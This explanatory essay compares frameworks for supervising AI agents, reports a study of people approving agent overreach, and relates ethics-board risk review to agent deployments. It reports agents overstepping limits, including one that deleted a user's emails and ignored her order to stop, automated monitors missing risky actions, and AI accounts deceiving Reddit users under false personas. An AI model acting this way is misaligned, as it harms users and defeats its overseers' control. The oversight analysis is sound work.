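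At Level 3 the AI agent does the work and the user advises. The agent asks which areas of the literature deserve more attention, and the user can comment, pause it or request changes, but may have no way to take over directly. At Level 4 the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off. It might need a password, or approval for the bullet-point format it has chosen for the report, whereas a Level 3 agent would have asked what the report should look like. At Level 5 the agent delivers the finished report with code and charts. The user can read a log, but can control the agent only by switching it off.

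Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an AI agent may run, with a new certificate whenever its tools or environment change. Their test for assigning the level fits badly with the idea that autonomy is a design choice. Testers first let the agent work alone, then gradually add help until it passes a set of tasks. The least help it needs determines its level. An unreliable agent that runs with nobody watching would fail the first round, so the test would rate its autonomy lower than it is.

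*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) defines six levels, modelled on SAE's driving automation levels, according to how people authorise an AI agent's work. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, offers them as a proposal for discussion. At Level 0 the AI only informs people. At Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 a whole plan. At Level 3 people set limits, such as expenses up to $1,000, and the agent asks about anything beyond them. At Level 4 people watch for anomalies. At Level 5 the agent can set its own goals, and Reavis considers this level unsuitable for companies today.

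*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels to the tasks an AI agent performs. It also grades the complexity of the agent's goals and its generality, meaning the range of roles and tasks it can handle. The other scales don't grade generality, although an agent that does only one job is much easier to supervise than one that does fifty.

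The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on agentic AI on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC asks organisations to decide first how much autonomy an AI agent needs. Turner explains the guidance's three terms for human involvement in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. A human in the loop approves actions beforehand, while a human on the loop monitors the activity and can intervene. When the human is out of the loop, nobody reviews the agent's activity.

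The table shows rough equivalents.

| Arrangement | Feng and colleagues | Reavis | NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent only informs | Level 1 | Level 0 | No term |
| A person approves each action | Level 1 | Level 1 | In the loop |
| A person approves or shapes the plan | Level 2 or 3 | Level 2 | In the loop |
| The AI agent asks about exceptions | Level 4 | Level 3 | In the loop for the exceptions |
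| People watch and can stop it | Level 5 | Level 4 | On the loop |
| Nobody reviews it | No level | No level | Out of the loop |

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. Feng and colleagues use Level 5 for an AI agent that carries out a user's request alone, while Reavis uses it for one that may choose its own goals. The NCSC's scale for network access gives its highest number, Level 4, to the most confined AI agents, which have no outside access.

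The "loop" terms can also be misread. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), a summary published a week after the guidance, lists AI agents that only suggest, those that act with a human approving each step and those that act alone, then gives the three terms in the same order. A reader would conclude that "on the loop" means step-by-step approval. An operator who writes down what the person does avoids this confusion.

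### Four questions for each kind of action

An operator can adapt the four questions behind the SAE levels to each kind of action an AI agent takes.

The actor is whoever carries out the step that changes something. If the AI agent prepares a refund and a clerk pays it, the clerk is the actor.

**Who watches?** The answer should name a person or program that monitors the action itself, not just a log that nobody reads. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends real-time monitoring and named people responsible for what the AI agent does.

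A person supervising an AI agent must be able to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent before the effect becomes permanent. If the payment company can cancel a refund within an hour, for example, a clerk who checks the list of refunds every 30 minutes and needs ten minutes to act can catch a mistake in time. A sent email can't be undone, so someone has to check it before the agent sends it.

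**In what domain?** The operator lists the tools, data, recipients, amounts and hours to which the other three answers apply. The software should refuse anything outside the list until that item has its own answers.

Together the answers give five supervision tiers, again with names instead of numbers.

| Setting | Who acts | Who watches | Who takes over | Example from the complaints system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
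| Advice | A person | The same person | Nobody needs to | A clerk pays refunds from a list the AI agent has drafted |
| Approval | The AI agent, once a person agrees | The approver, before the action | The approver, while the action waits | The AI agent pays a refund after a clerk approves it |
| Watched | The AI agent | A person, as it happens | The watcher, before the effect is permanent | Correcting order records during office hours |
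| On call | The AI agent | Software that raises alerts | A named person within a set time, while the AI agent pauses | Sorting complaints, with unusual ones left for a clerk |
| Unattended | The AI agent | Software; people read the log later | Software, which stops the job and restores the earlier state | Summarising last month's complaints overnight |

Watched supervision resembles SAE Level 2, on-call supervision Level 3 and unattended operation Level 4. Approval has no real equivalent on the road, because a car at 100 km/h can't wait while its driver thinks. An AI agent can usually wait at a prompt overnight, so approval avoids the hurried handover that makes Level 3 cars difficult, but it adds delay.

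### Permission modes in coding agents

Developers of coding agents already offer most of these settings. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes two such products. Anthropic's Claude Code has "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules for tools, commands, file paths and web domains, and an auto mode in which a model reviews actions. OpenAI's Codex combines approval modes, fixed policies and a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

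| Mode | Who acts | Who watches | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | The AI agent, once the user agrees | The user, before the action | The user, while the action waits |
| Automated review | The AI agent | A second model | The user, for whatever the model passes on |
| Allow | The AI agent | Nobody, unless someone chooses to look | Whoever notices afterwards |
| Deny | Nobody | The software | Nobody needs to |

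The operator answers the fourth question by setting the file paths, web domains and sandbox. A programmer might allow edits in one project folder, require a prompt before the AI agent installs software and forbid it to publish anything. The "allow" mode needs care because, unless the operator adds monitoring and a way to recover, it has nobody in the second column and no plan in the third, even though it looks like the most advanced setting. Automated review fills part of that gap, but in a stress test that Yan cites, such systems missed some risky actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

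These modes depend on software that blocks the action. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an AI agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her inbox and ignore her order to stop. The NCSC says an instruction can fail when software compresses the material the model is working from during a long task and an important constraint drops out. The agency suggests repeating critical instructions and advises against relying on prompts alone.

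### What people approve

Yan's experiment tested whether people without a software background can supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. In August 2026, 121 US residents completed it online, and Yan analysed 113 of them after applying exclusion rules set in advance. Everyone faced the same 18 actions. The day's goals required 11, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the goals, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

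The participants worked in one of three ways:

- Step by step: 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- Automated review: a model allowed eight actions and passed ten on to the 44 people in this group. The ten included all seven overreach actions, so this was not unattended operation.
- Own rules: 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, namely spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions outside the categories ran automatically.

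| | Step by step | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the step-by-step group (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

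The rules did little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach that came back to them as prompts. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. The clearest case is private information. No required action involved any, so "never" would not have blocked any required work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. The "ask" rules also brought back 56 overreach actions to which participants had answered "never" before the task, and they approved 24 of them.

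The experiment doesn't support approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after the first few dozen, as an explanation. The step-by-step group saw the most prompts and was the strictest, and decisions took only a little over two minutes in the whole session. Yan expects fatigue to matter in longer use but did not measure it. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt that they had already been careful. The data are not enough to test this, because the approval rate in the rules group covers only the actions that people had chosen to see.

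Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. Yan counts a call to the airport to confirm the flight as overreach because nobody asked for it, but 88 per cent of the step-by-step group allowed it. Without that call, the approval rates are still about 32 per cent for step by step, 40 per cent for automated review and 61 per cent for own rules, so the pattern doesn't depend on it. The study involved no real money or mail, and Yan recruited extra people only for the rules group. The original random sample gave a similar result, but it had only 16 people in that group.

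In the automated review, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, but people then let almost half of them through. If the software had refused everything the model flagged, it would have blocked all seven, but also three of the 11 required actions. An operator might accept that trade-off for deletions and payments but not for calendar entries. The model also might not do as well on a day that nobody had scripted.

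Participants in all three groups reported high control, so asking staff whether they feel in control won't reveal weak supervision. Staff may also misjudge when they need to step in. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give instructions because they didn't know how much the agent would do in response.

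### Making approval count

In a survey by the software company Dynatrace, cited in Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), people verified 69 per cent of the decisions that AI agents made. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the checks, and requiring approval provides little control if people always give it. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two AI agents that could earn money, one by itself and the other after a simple click from its user, and consider their risks similar.

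An operator can check the records for signs that requests are being approved without real review. Goujon, an IBM architect, treats a refusal rate of zero as a warning sign, though Goujon's book describes a design and reports no measurements. The operator could also slip a few test requests that should be refused into the queue, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist, and count how many the clerk approves. A handful of tests a month would give only a rough count, but it would measure the clerk's attention directly, unlike the refusal rate or a questionnaire.

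The wording of the approval request also matters. A driver can see the road, whereas a clerk may see only the AI agent's own description of what it is about to do. In Yan's study, every group saw the same neutral description, but real products don't guarantee neutral wording. Under Goujon's design, software may base an authorisation only on facts that another component has confirmed, and anything the AI agent states about itself can make the decision stricter but never looser. In his example of a price discount, a low confidence score from the AI agent lowers the maximum discount, and a high score changes nothing. On the same principle, the refund screen should take the amount and the recipient from the payment request itself.

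Yan suggests ways to reduce the number of prompts. After a user has approved several messages to the same person, the software could offer a rule that allows messages to that person, while still asking before it messages strangers. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel. Both turn a vague "ask" into a decision, though the countdown protects only users who are watching the screen.

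### A domain for a general-purpose AI agent

A general-purpose AI agent has no operational design domain, since the same software may book a flight, edit a spreadsheet and answer a complaint. The right answer to "who takes over?" may therefore change from one task to the next.

The usual response is to narrow an AI agent's domain by limiting its tools and data. The retailer could let its agent pay refunds of up to $50, on orders from the past 90 days, to the card the customer used. Reavis gives similar examples, such as permission to change configuration files but not delete them, and he insists that software enforce the limits. In Goujon's design, an AI agent can act only where a policy applies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners advise organisations to keep AI agents to low-risk tasks and deploy them in stages.

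The reply is partly right, but a permission boundary, unlike an operational design domain, reflects only what the operator allows. An agent can stay inside the boundary and still do the job badly, for instance by refunding $40 to the wrong customer. The retailer therefore has to test the agent on permitted tasks in the rehearsal setting before relying on it.

Broad boundaries are also hard to enforce. Yan's program used a language model to sort tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, from their names and descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule based on its labels failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut that to 11 per cent, but unnecessary prompts and blocks rose from 4 to 7 per cent. Yan had picked many ambiguous tools for this test, so ordinary tools may cause fewer errors. Still, allowing only a short list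 of named tools is safer than forbidding "anything that deletes".

### No universal safe stop

A car that fails can usually pull over, but an AI agent that stops may leave a task half done, which may be worse than finishing it or never starting. For example, if the agent halts after paying a refund but before marking the order as refunded, a clerk may pay the customer again.

Stopping an agent can itself be difficult. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they cannot be shut down from a single point. The NCSC wants operators to be able to halt an AI agent immediately, but warns that ending its process may not be enough. Operators may also have to cut its network access and its connection to the model. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a soft pause,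 which suspends one troubled task while the rest of the system keeps running.

Goujon proposes rollback, a return to an earlier stable state, as the equivalent of a minimal risk condition. In his design, every action an AI agent takes by itself must be reversible in less than five minutes. Anything irreversible goes to a person, however minor. For a job with several steps, the plan includes a compensating step for each, and the software runs these in reverse order if something fails. If the complaints system reserved a replacement product, canceled an invoice and then failed to book the courier, the software would restore the invoice and then release the product.

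Rollback is the best available way to stop an AI agent safely. It also gives the operator a clear test for unattended work, because the agent shouldn't take an action alone if nobody can say how to undo it. But rollback only restores records, and people may already have acted on them. A customer who saw a cancelled invoice, for example, may have stopped a bank transfer. Sometimes it is also better to finish a task than to undo it. In one of Goujon's examples, a shipping step fails and the software finds another carrier, so the order still goes out. Someone therefore has to work out a safe stop for each task and test it before the agent runs unattended.

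### Actions faster than a reader

A driver can supervise a car by watching because the driver sees the events the car is responding to as they happen. An AI agent can act faster than anyone can read. Goujon expects a simple action in his system to take one or two seconds, including authorisation. Yan's step-by-step group needed about eight seconds per action, with a plain description and no real consequences. At that pace, one person would need about 39 hours to read the roughly 17,600 actions in the July attack on Hugging Face.

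Slowing the AI agent down is reasonable where speed has little value, as with refunds that customers expect within days. The operator can also have software monitor the agent and have people respond only to its alerts. TechTarget describes circuit breakers, which automatically halt an AI agent when it exceeds a spending or request-rate limit. These catch excessive activity but would miss a single badly chosen email. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are around, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

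Actions that do immediate, permanent harm need approval beforehand, or a person should do them, because faster review or a better alarm would come too late.

### Several settings in one session

Reavis asks whether an AI system should have one autonomy level or several, and worries that several would make his framework unwieldy. A car can change levels during a trip, but its driver has only one role at a time. An AI agent may be reading records unattended while an email awaits approval and a third task has just triggered an alert, and the same clerk may be responsible for all three.

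Setting supervision by kind of action handles most of this, because the clerk then needs to know only what to do about the item on the screen, not the level of the whole system. But the screen has to make that clear, because a clerk who believes an email is waiting for approval when it has already gone out is worse off than one who knows that nobody checks emails before they are sent.

The settings also affect one another. Before a refund reaches the clerk, the AI agent has read the complaint, found the order and judged that the customer deserves the money, all without supervision. If it misread the complaint, the refund request will still look normal. The clerk can catch the error only if the customer's letter and the order appear next to the approval button.

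## How ethics boards sort studies by risk

A clerk who approves a refund judges one action at a time. An ethics board judges a whole study before it starts, using a written protocol that describes the participants and what the researchers plan to do with them. In the United States, the amount of review depends on the Common Rule, which covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. The tests appear in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, and a researcher can apply them in this order:

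| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is it research? | A systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge | If not, the rule does not apply |
| Does it involve human subjects? | Living people whom researchers contact or treat, or whose identifiable private information or samples they use | If not, the rule does not apply |
| Is it exempt? | All the work with subjects fits one or more of eight categories | If so, no board review, or a limited one |
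| Can the board expedite it? | Minimal risk, and only procedures on a published list | If so, the chair or one or more experienced members review it |
| None of the above | | The full board meets |

### What the rule covers and exempts

Ethics boards first ask whether an activity is research, which depends on its purpose. A hospital that counts infections on its own wards to improve its cleaning is usually not doing research, but it is if it designs the count to find out which cleaning method other hospitals should use. The rule also excludes journalism and oral history about particular people, public health surveillance, criminal investigations and national security operations, although some of these can hurt people as badly as a study can.

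The answer to the second question often depends on whether researchers can readily identify anyone. A scientist who studies stored tissue with no names attached has no human subjects in the legal sense. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) notes that new technologies, including AI, are making it easier to re-identify the people such material came from. Federal agencies must therefore re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years.

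The eight exempt categories include research on normal teaching methods, many surveys and interviews, taste tests of wholesome food, and some reuse of existing records. A board member still does a limited review for some of these categories, mainly of privacy protections.

Studies can be exempt because of who runs them and what they are for, even if they are not among the safest. Federal agencies' studies of public benefit programmes, for example, are exempt even when they test changes in how much a programme pays or how people qualify. Such a study could affect someone's income far more than a blood test would affect their health.

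A full board has at least five members. At least one must work mainly in science, one mainly outside it, and one must have no other tie to the institution. A majority of members must attend, including at least one non-scientist, and a majority of those present must approve the study. A five-member board can therefore approve a study with two votes if only three members attend. The institution's officials may stop a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has turned down.

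### Minimal risk

A study counts as minimal risk only if researchers anticipate a "probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort" no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests. Because the definition includes discomfort, a board has to consider embarrassment and distress as well as injury.

The more probable of two harms can be the less serious. Drawing blood hurts nearly everyone a little and bruises some people. A sedative may harm almost no one but, very rarely, stop someone breathing. The definition gives no method for combining probability and magnitude. A board that multiplied them might rate the blood draw and the sedative alike, because the low probability of a grave harm would offset its severity. A board that compared each kind of harm separately, bruises with everyday bruises and deaths with everyday deaths, would probably object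 to the sedative. It would also need figures for the everyday risk of death, which few boards are likely to have.

The comparison with daily life gives board members a familiar starting point, and the comparison with routine examinations lets them treat an ordinary blood test as minimal risk with little argument. Neither comparison sets a numerical threshold. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children*, the proceedings of a consensus conference, explains that the regulators deliberately left the thresholds undefined so that each board would decide for itself.

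### The 1998 list

To qualify for expedited review, a study must also involve only procedures on a list that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in identical versions (FDA, 1998). The list took effect on 9 November 1998 and has nine categories, the last two of which apply only to studies already under way.

The entry for blood samples has the most exact limits. According to HHS (1998), over eight weeks researchers may take up to 550 ml from a healthy, non-pregnant adult who weighs at least 110 pounds (50 kg). From anyone else, including children, they may take up to 50 ml or 3 ml per kilogram of body weight, whichever is less. They may draw blood from either group at most twice a week. A 10 kg child can therefore give up to 30 ml, and a 70 kg pregnant woman can give up to 50 ml, an eleventh of the limit if she were healthy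 and not pregnant.

Another entry covers samples that researchers can collect without breaking the skin, such as nail clippings, saliva and milk teeth that have fallen out. A third covers non-invasive measurements that are routine in clinics, such as ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging, but not X-rays or anything that requires sedation.

A study has to pass both tests. HHS warns that being on the list does not make a procedure minimal risk. Interviews are on the list, but interviewing torture survivors about their torture could cause much more distress than daily life does, so the study would go to the full board. A single dental X-ray may well be minimal risk, but it isn't on the list, so a study that adds one for research purposes also goes to the full board.

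The current regulation weakens that warning a little. Before the 2018 revision, a reviewer had to find that a listed study was minimal risk. Now expedited review may proceed "unless the reviewer determines that the study involves more than minimal risk". The new wording won't change a careful reviewer's answer, but a hurried reviewer may let more studies through. Expedited reviewers can approve a study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it.

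HHS is supposed to evaluate the list at least every eight years. Its *Requests for Comments* shows that it last asked the public about the list in October 2007.

### Three studies

Suppose a sociologist asks 400 adults about their drug use through an online form that records no names or other identifying details. This counts as research with human subjects because the sociologist interacts with people to collect information. It is exempt, however sensitive the questions are, because nobody can readily work out who gave which answer. If the form recorded names, a leak could expose people to prosecution, and the study would need at least a limited review of its privacy protections. An anonymous drug survey of schoolchildren would not be exempt, because for children this exemption covers only educational tests and some observation of public behaviour.

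A physiologist wants to draw 30 ml of blood from healthy adults once a week for eight weeks. A single experienced board member can approve the study because the total of 240 ml is well within the limit and an ordinary blood draw is a routine medical test. If the physiologist instead drew 5 ml three times a week, the total would fall to 120 ml, but the draws would be too frequent under the rule and the full board would have to meet. *Expedited reviews call for same due diligence* gives a similar example with an infant and notes that such a study can still go ahead after the board reviews it.

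In the third case, a company tests a drug that is not yet on the market. Studies that need FDA's permission to use an investigational drug are not on the list, so the full board reviews the trial even if the company expects few side effects. The board must find that:

- the design exposes subjects to no unnecessary risk;
- the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and knowledge;
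- the company will select subjects fairly, seek their informed consent and protect their privacy.

Where appropriate, the board also requires a plan for monitoring the data during the trial. A trial of a drug already on sale can qualify for expedited review only if it needs no such permission, does not significantly raise the drug's risks and poses minimal risk overall.

### Device trials and the regulator

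The FDA's rules for medical devices make a separate distinction between significant and nonsignificant risk. A significant-risk device is one that could seriously harm a subject's health, safety or welfare. Many implants and life-sustaining devices fall into this class. The trial's sponsor judges the risk first, and if it considers the risk nonsignificant, it has to explain why to the board.

If the board agrees and approves the study, the trial can start without an application to FDA, under a shorter set of requirements. If the board disagrees, the sponsor must first get FDA's approval for an "investigational device exemption", which is unrelated to exempt research and lets the sponsor use a device that FDA has not cleared for sale. The board therefore decides whether FDA also reviews the trial, although FDA can overrule that decision.

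A device study can be classed as nonsignificant risk and still exceed minimal risk. The device test concerns the potential for serious harm, while the minimal-risk test compares all harm and discomfort with those of daily life. A new skin patch that often causes a painful rash might pose no serious danger, and so need no application to FDA, but cause more discomfort than daily life does. The full board would then have to review the study.

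### The 2018 revision and the plans of 2026

The Common Rule hardly changed between 1991 and 2017. Agencies published a revision in January 2017, known as the 2018 requirements, and institutions had to comply with most of it from 21 January 2019. It changed the review tracks mainly by moving studies to lighter ones. It exempted brief, harmless behavioural experiments with consenting adults, such as solving puzzles in a noisy room, and research on health records that a separate privacy law already protects. It also allowed people to give "broad consent" to future research on their stored samples, after which a board checks only a few points before each study.

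Tsan, an expert whom Kusterbeck interviewed, says that the wider exemptions and the end of compulsory annual review for most expedited studies save researchers and boards a lot of time. But Tsan also complains that the revision included nothing specific to strengthen the protection of subjects. That is a fair criticism of the tracks, though institutions could have reviewers spend the saved time on riskier studies.

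HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a possible revision that would exempt more low-risk research and make it easier to review very small changes to a protocol. According to the agenda entry, quoted in Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026), the revision would bring a "more risk-based application" of the requirements. Outside the government, the National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) also recommends matching the strictness of research rules to the risk.

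The Israeli science writer בליזובסקי (2026), in *ממשל טראמפ מתכנן הקלות בפיקוח על מחקרים בבני אדם*, pointed out in October that HHS had published no wording for the new exemptions, so nobody could tell which studies would leave the present tracks or who would decide. HHS acknowledges that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. FDA's rules on human subjects could also change. In 2022 the agency proposed bringing them closer to the Common Rule, but it had not finished by April 2026.

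### Whose daily life?

The Common Rule's definition of minimal risk does not specify whose daily life sets the standard. It omits the word "healthy," which the national commission whose recommendations led to the rule had used in its standard for children. That standard referred to the daily lives and routine examinations of healthy children, as *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* recounts.

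One reading compares a study's risks with those in the subjects' own lives. A child with leukaemia has frequent blood tests and sometimes a needle in the spine, so another spinal needle for research would not be unusual for that child. This reading takes account of how subjects would experience a procedure. Its weakness is that people who are sick or live in dangerous places could face greater research risks with less review because they already face more risk than others.

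The other reading compares every study's risks with those in the life of an average healthy person. This treats people more equally and gives boards that adopt it the same starting standard. A board can still estimate the risk for a study's actual subjects, so a blood draw from someone with a clotting disorder may exceed minimal risk. The blood limits in the 1998 list work similarly, with a lower ceiling for people who are pregnant, ill or very light. This seems the better reading for sorting studies, because a study should not get lighter review when its subjects are worse off.

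A definition based on everyday risks still has the problem that ordinary life is fairly dangerous. California Healthline's *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees* summarises press coverage of a study led by Ezekiel Emanuel and David Wendler of the National Institutes of Health. It puts children's risk of going to hospital with an injury as high as one in 250, and the daily risk of accidental death at ages 15 to 19 at one in 100,000. The second figure can't be right as a daily risk, since it would mean that about one teenager in 270 died in an accident every year. That error doesn't affect the main finding, which is that boards routinely reject studies that are substantially safer than the everyday risks the definition would allow.

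The boards may be too cautious, or they may be right to be stricter than the definition. People accept the risk of driving or playing football because they get something out of it, whereas a research subject may take a risk entirely for the benefit of others. If that difference justifies the boards' strictness, the definition is a poor guide to what they should allow.

### How far boards agree

Shah, Whittle and colleagues surveyed 188 IRB chairs about research with children for *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), and the chairs placed the same procedures in different risk categories. For research with children, the category affects whether a study can be approved as well as who reviews it. As *Trials and Tribulations of Protecting Children from Environmental Hazards* explains, a study that offers a child no benefit may generally exceed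 minimal risk only by a "minor increase", so one board could approve a protocol that another would reject.

Excessive caution also does harm. Shah and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of medicines lacked enough data for use in children, which leaves doctors to guess. A survey of chairs can't show how often whole boards disagree, because members may change one another's minds in a meeting.

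Experts disagree about the risks of research that links existing records, as well as about the risks of medical procedures. *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk*, a 2024 study, reports "fundamental disagreements" about the risks after a panel of IRB experts commented on model answers for an ethics application. One participant said that conservative institutions might rate a study of sensitive, identifiable records above minimal risk, while others would see only data gathering and call the risk minimal. The panel was commenting on wording for an application, so the study doesn't show how often real decisions differ.

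Ethics board chairs seem to find some of these judgements hard. A later survey, *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, sampled chairs at leading US medical schools and hospitals with federal research funding. The chairs thought that additional measures would help them weigh the risks and benefits of early trials, when researchers know least about a treatment.

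Variation matters most near the threshold, where a small difference of opinion changes the whole procedure. *The ethical justification for inclusion of neonates in pragmatic randomized clinical trials* criticises boards for sorting studies into only two classes, minimal risk and everything above it. A study that barely exceeds minimal risk may get the same treatment as the most dangerous one, which wastes reviewers' time. The paper recommends judging risk on a continuous scale. That would help a board decide how closely to examine a study, but an institution still needs a cut-off to decide who examines it.

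Since January 2020, most federally funded studies that run at several US institutions have had to use a single ethics board. This prevents one hospital's board from approving a protocol that another hospital's board rejects. Two similar studies can still get different decisions if they go to different boards, and a mistake by the single board now affects every site in a study.

### Effects that boards leave out

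Under the regulation, a board weighing risks against benefits should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Suppose a survey finds that tenants in a subsidised housing scheme rarely look for better-paid work. Politicians might use the result to close the scheme, and some respondents could lose their homes. The board may consider the risk that a tenant's answers leak, but it should not consider what politicians may do with the findings.

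The regulation gives no reason for this limit, but there are good arguments for it. A board can examine a consent form or a dose, but the political effects of a finding depend on people and events that nobody can foresee. If members could block a study because they disliked its likely conclusions, they could censor research on controversial topics. And a board that had to consider society as a whole would have less time for the research subjects it exists to protect.

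The rule is nevertheless lopsided, because a board may count the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour but may not count harm from applying that knowledge against it. This does little damage for most studies, since other institutions can debate a finding before anyone acts on it. The rule is much harder to defend when a result could be dangerous as soon as it is published, such as a method for making a virus spread more easily. The White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk biology covers that case separately, by requiring researchers and their institutions to consider what an experiment could produce.

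People outside the study can also be harmed directly, for instance if a subject in a vaccine trial infects a relative. The exclusion for long-range effects of applying knowledge doesn't cover such harm, but the regulation's test for approval mentions only risks to subjects. *The ethical justification for inclusion of neonates in pragmatic randomized clinical trials* recommends that boards also evaluate risks to non-participants. The Common Rule does require institutions to report unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others", but only after the problems have appeared.

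## Setting review tracks for agent deployments and experiments

An operator can adopt the ethics board practice of reviewing work before it begins, and keep that review separate from supervision. A reviewer decides whether the AI agent should handle refunds at all, and within what limits, before the retailer's clerk sees any refund requests.

### Three tracks and a sample list

The operator can reduce the ethics boards' sequence to three tracks and assign each kind of action to the first track whose test it passes.

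| Track | Test | Before the AI agent starts |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed and log | The action stays inside the operator's systems, affects no third party, and staff can undo it | The team records the plan |
| Single reviewer | Low risk, and on a published list | One qualified person outside the team approves the plan or asks for changes |
| Full committee | Everything else | A committee approves, changes or refuses the plan |

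"Low risk" here means that a mistake would cost any one person no more than a few minutes or a small sum that the operator can promptly repay. The AI agent must also deceive nobody and reveal nothing private. The retailer's list might look like this:

| Activity | Money | Recipients | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering people who wrote first | None | The sender only; 300 replies a day | That person's messages and orders |
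| Refunding orders from the past 90 days | $50 a refund, $1,000 a day | The card the customer used | Order and payment records |
| Telling customers about a delay | None | Customers with an open order; one message per delay | Name, address, order number |
| Reordering stock | $500 an order, $2,000 a week | Suppliers under contract | No customer data |
| Asking organisations a factual question | None | Five a day, at addresses they publish for enquiries | No personal data |
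| Surveying volunteers | $10 a person | 100 adults who have agreed to take part | Answers without names |

The figures are only examples. One way to set a daily cap is to estimate how many mistakes the staff could correct the next day. Every message should also identify its sender as an AI agent and include a way to reach a person.

As with the ethics boards' 1998 list, a plan has to pass both tests. A plan to let the AI agent handle injury reports goes to the committee because, although answering people who wrote first is on the list for agents, a wrong answer to someone whose child was burned by a faulty heater could do serious harm. A plan to post the shop's opening hours on a neighbourhood forum is probably harmless, but it also goes to the committee because it isn't on the list. If similar requests keep coming, the committee can add an entry for them.

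A reviewer who wants to refuse a plan passes it to the committee, as expedited reviewers do in ethics review. The committee needs at least one member from outside the organisation and one who regularly deals with the people the AI agent will contact.

Reviewing plans beforehand is most useful where supervision would come too late, as with an email that can't be unsent. Ethics boards also protect people who bear a risk for someone else's benefit, a concern that applies to agent plans too. A customer gains from a prompt refund, but a stranger who receives an unrequested survey gains nothing, so the reviewer should ask what recipients gain from each plan. The list keeps routine plans away from the committee, which leaves its members time for the difficult ones.

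### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments over roughly four months. The comments earned 137 "deltas", which users award to arguments that changed or seriously challenged their view. Some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers also had a model guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt, which falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

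This plan belongs with the full committee because it involved deceiving strangers. Ho (2025) reports that a Zurich faculty ethics committee had reviewed the study the year before, as one of four in a project. According to 404 Media, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers informed nobody beforehand and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The committee could not stop them because its opinions were not legally binding.

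The forum's moderators add in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the researchers switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. An operator can prevent both problems by withholding credentials until the committee approves and issuing them only for the approved method.

The researchers say they checked every comment for harmful content. That check could not fix the plan, because a comment may seem harmless and still be written in the voice of an invented rape victim.

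The university called the study's risks minimal and its insights important in a reply quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed, saying that manipulating people through deception and without consent is not "low risk". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

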